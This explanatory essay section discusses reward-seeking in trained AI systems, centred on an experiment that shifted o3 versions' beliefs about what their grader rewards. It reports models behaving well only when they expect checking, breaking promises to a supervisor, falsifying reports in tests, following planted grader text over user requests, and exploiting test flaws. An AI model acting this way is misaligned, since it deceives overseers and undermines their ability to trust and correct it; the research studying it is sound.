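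Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect a simpler failure than scheming. A scheming system behaves well only to serve some long-term aim, so it has to keep track of that aim and of when good behaviour stops serving it. If training never uses this extra reasoning, the system may lose it and just seek whatever training selects for. Such a system would be less alarming than a schemer, but it still wouldn't have the goal the designers chose.

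### Learning to please the grader

A system that seeks what training selects for might work out what its grader rewards and act on that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means getting high reward by doing something the designers didn't intend. For example, a system playing a boat-racing game hacked its reward by going in circles to collect points, although it had no concept of reward. A model that chooses not to cheat on a coding test because it expects the grader to notice is seeking reward without hacking it, and it behaves well only while it thinks someone is checking.

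Finding a better goal may not solve the problem of reward-seeking. A competent reward-seeker gets full reward even under a perfect objective, so it makes no mistakes for training to correct.

Asking a model whether it would side with its grader is unreliable, because the model may recognize the question as a test. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI instead changed what models believed. They started with four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred the opposite, while in another's, these preferences were reversed.

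For a style $f$, they measured

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The first term is the share of answers in style $f$ when the grader $G$ supposedly prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite. The second is the same share with the preferences swapped. The gap would be 1 for a model that always followed the grader, −1 for one that always followed the other party, and 0 for one that ignored both.

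The method needs two opposed parties because models infer what one party wants from what another wants. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents claiming that EU law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership supported EU law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues used three style choices and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Covering both directions of preference took 36 trained copies of each o3 version, which they tested on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some of the other sets.

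They then tried a choice that matters more than code style. The new documents claimed either that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
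|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promises at a rate close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so they probably did not teach it to lie. The big change was the drop to 9%, which happened even though the leadership in that condition supposedly wanted the task finished at all costs. The model's honesty depended on its estimate of the grader's preferences. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, also showed a small difference for the early version and a large one for the late version.

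The measurement passed most of its checks. Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

All four versions of o3 came from one training run, and none had received safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. A model would show the same gap whether it valued the grader's approval for its own sake or wanted it to protect some other aim. Nobody knows how close the original training objective was to what OpenAI wanted, so the experiment can't show what training on a perfect objective would produce.

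The effect may not be general, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) describes a course project that tried to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. One course project on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it makes Meinke's statement two days later that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking look too sweeping.

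### Why varied training might make it worse

When an agent learns to run right instead of fetching the coin, the natural remedy is to vary its training by moving the coin around. But this variety may also encourage reward-seeking.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

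Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. If 1,000 training episodes all take place in one environment, a habit suited to that environment could earn reward 1,000 times. If the episodes are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit could earn reward only 10 times, but working out what the grader rewards could still earn it 1,000 times. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis. In its toy model, reward-seeking could come to dominate even if it was very rare at the start, as long as training was varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

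This reasoning explains why reward-seeking might beat a collection of narrow habits, but not why it would beat a sincere desire to do what people want, which also applies in every environment. A reward-seeker has an advantage if the grader is flawed, because it can exploit the flaws. If the grader is perfect, both earn the same reward, and the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. A perfect objective would therefore remove this advantage but wouldn't rule out reward-seeking. Van der Weij and colleagues compared their framework with real training runs, but a theory of which traits spread can't by itself establish a particular model's goals.

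### Whether there is a goal to install

Some people think it is a mistake to treat finding a goal and installing it as separate jobs. *We cannot directly choose an AGI's utility function* warns that separating them confuses beginners. Computers follow their programs exactly, but no instruction in a programming language means "carry out the plan that will lead to a cure for cancer". In reinforcement learning, people choose only what the training process selects for.

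The post's author also expects developers to add rewards for discovering interesting patterns, because agents learn slowly when reward from outside is rare. As a result, an AI might come to value knowledge and computing power for their own sake. Singh and colleagues' experiments suggest that a search could cause this problem even with the right criterion. An agent that fully adopted their reward for opening boxes as its goal would want to open boxes whether or not there was any food.

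The usual reason to expect an AI to have a utility function, even one that people didn't choose, is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It says that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. According to the post, superintelligent systems will probably fit this description, but early advanced systems are likely to have conflicting desires, much as people do, which settle into a single function only after the systems have modified themselves several times. If so, designers should worry less about finding the ideal function and more about which desires a system starts with and which ones survive.

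According to *Superintelligence 20*, Bostrom thought people don't try to stop their values from changing partly because people aren't well described as utility maximizers. The reading group discussed why an AI would fit that description any better, and one answer was that if designers understood an AI well enough to build it, it might lack the biases that hide such changes from people. This answer is weak for neural networks because developers train them without understanding them in detail.

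A commenter on the post about utility functions replied that people know, in outline, how to build a system with a chosen goal. Given an accurate model of the world, designers could identify a few of the model's variables, define utility in terms of them, and have the system pick the action with the best predicted result. Wentworth's plan to retarget an AI's search at a concept it has already learned is similar. The commenter admitted that their method would be easier to use for a goal about sand than for one about goodness. Another commenter suggested that if people had a language interface good enough to make an AI count grains of sand, they could use it to say "do what is good".

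The second commenter was partly right, since people now give AI systems goals in ordinary sentences every day. But a system takes its goals from instructions only if training has taught it to. Højmark and colleagues describe a late version of o3 that was asked for an odd number but gave an even one after noticing stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

Current training methods don't seem to let anyone choose an AI's goal directly, but the training objective may still matter. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. On one style choice, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points before similar training and 15 after. If rewarding exploits makes models more attentive to the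 grader, searching for an objective with fewer exploits is still worthwhile.

Designers would need to search for the training arrangement that produces the best system, though, rather than the goal that looks best on paper. The reward design problem already has this form, because its fitness function scores the trained agent and not the reward. A clumsy reward that reliably produced a considerate care robot would be better than a perfect one that produced a robot focused on maximizing its score, provided designers could tell the two robots apart in tests.

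Like any fresh test, a measure of reward-seeking would lose much of its value if designers added it to the fitness function, because the search could then favour a system that had learned to hide its interest in the grader. Designers would learn more by using the measure to audit versions of the system saved during training, where Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking.
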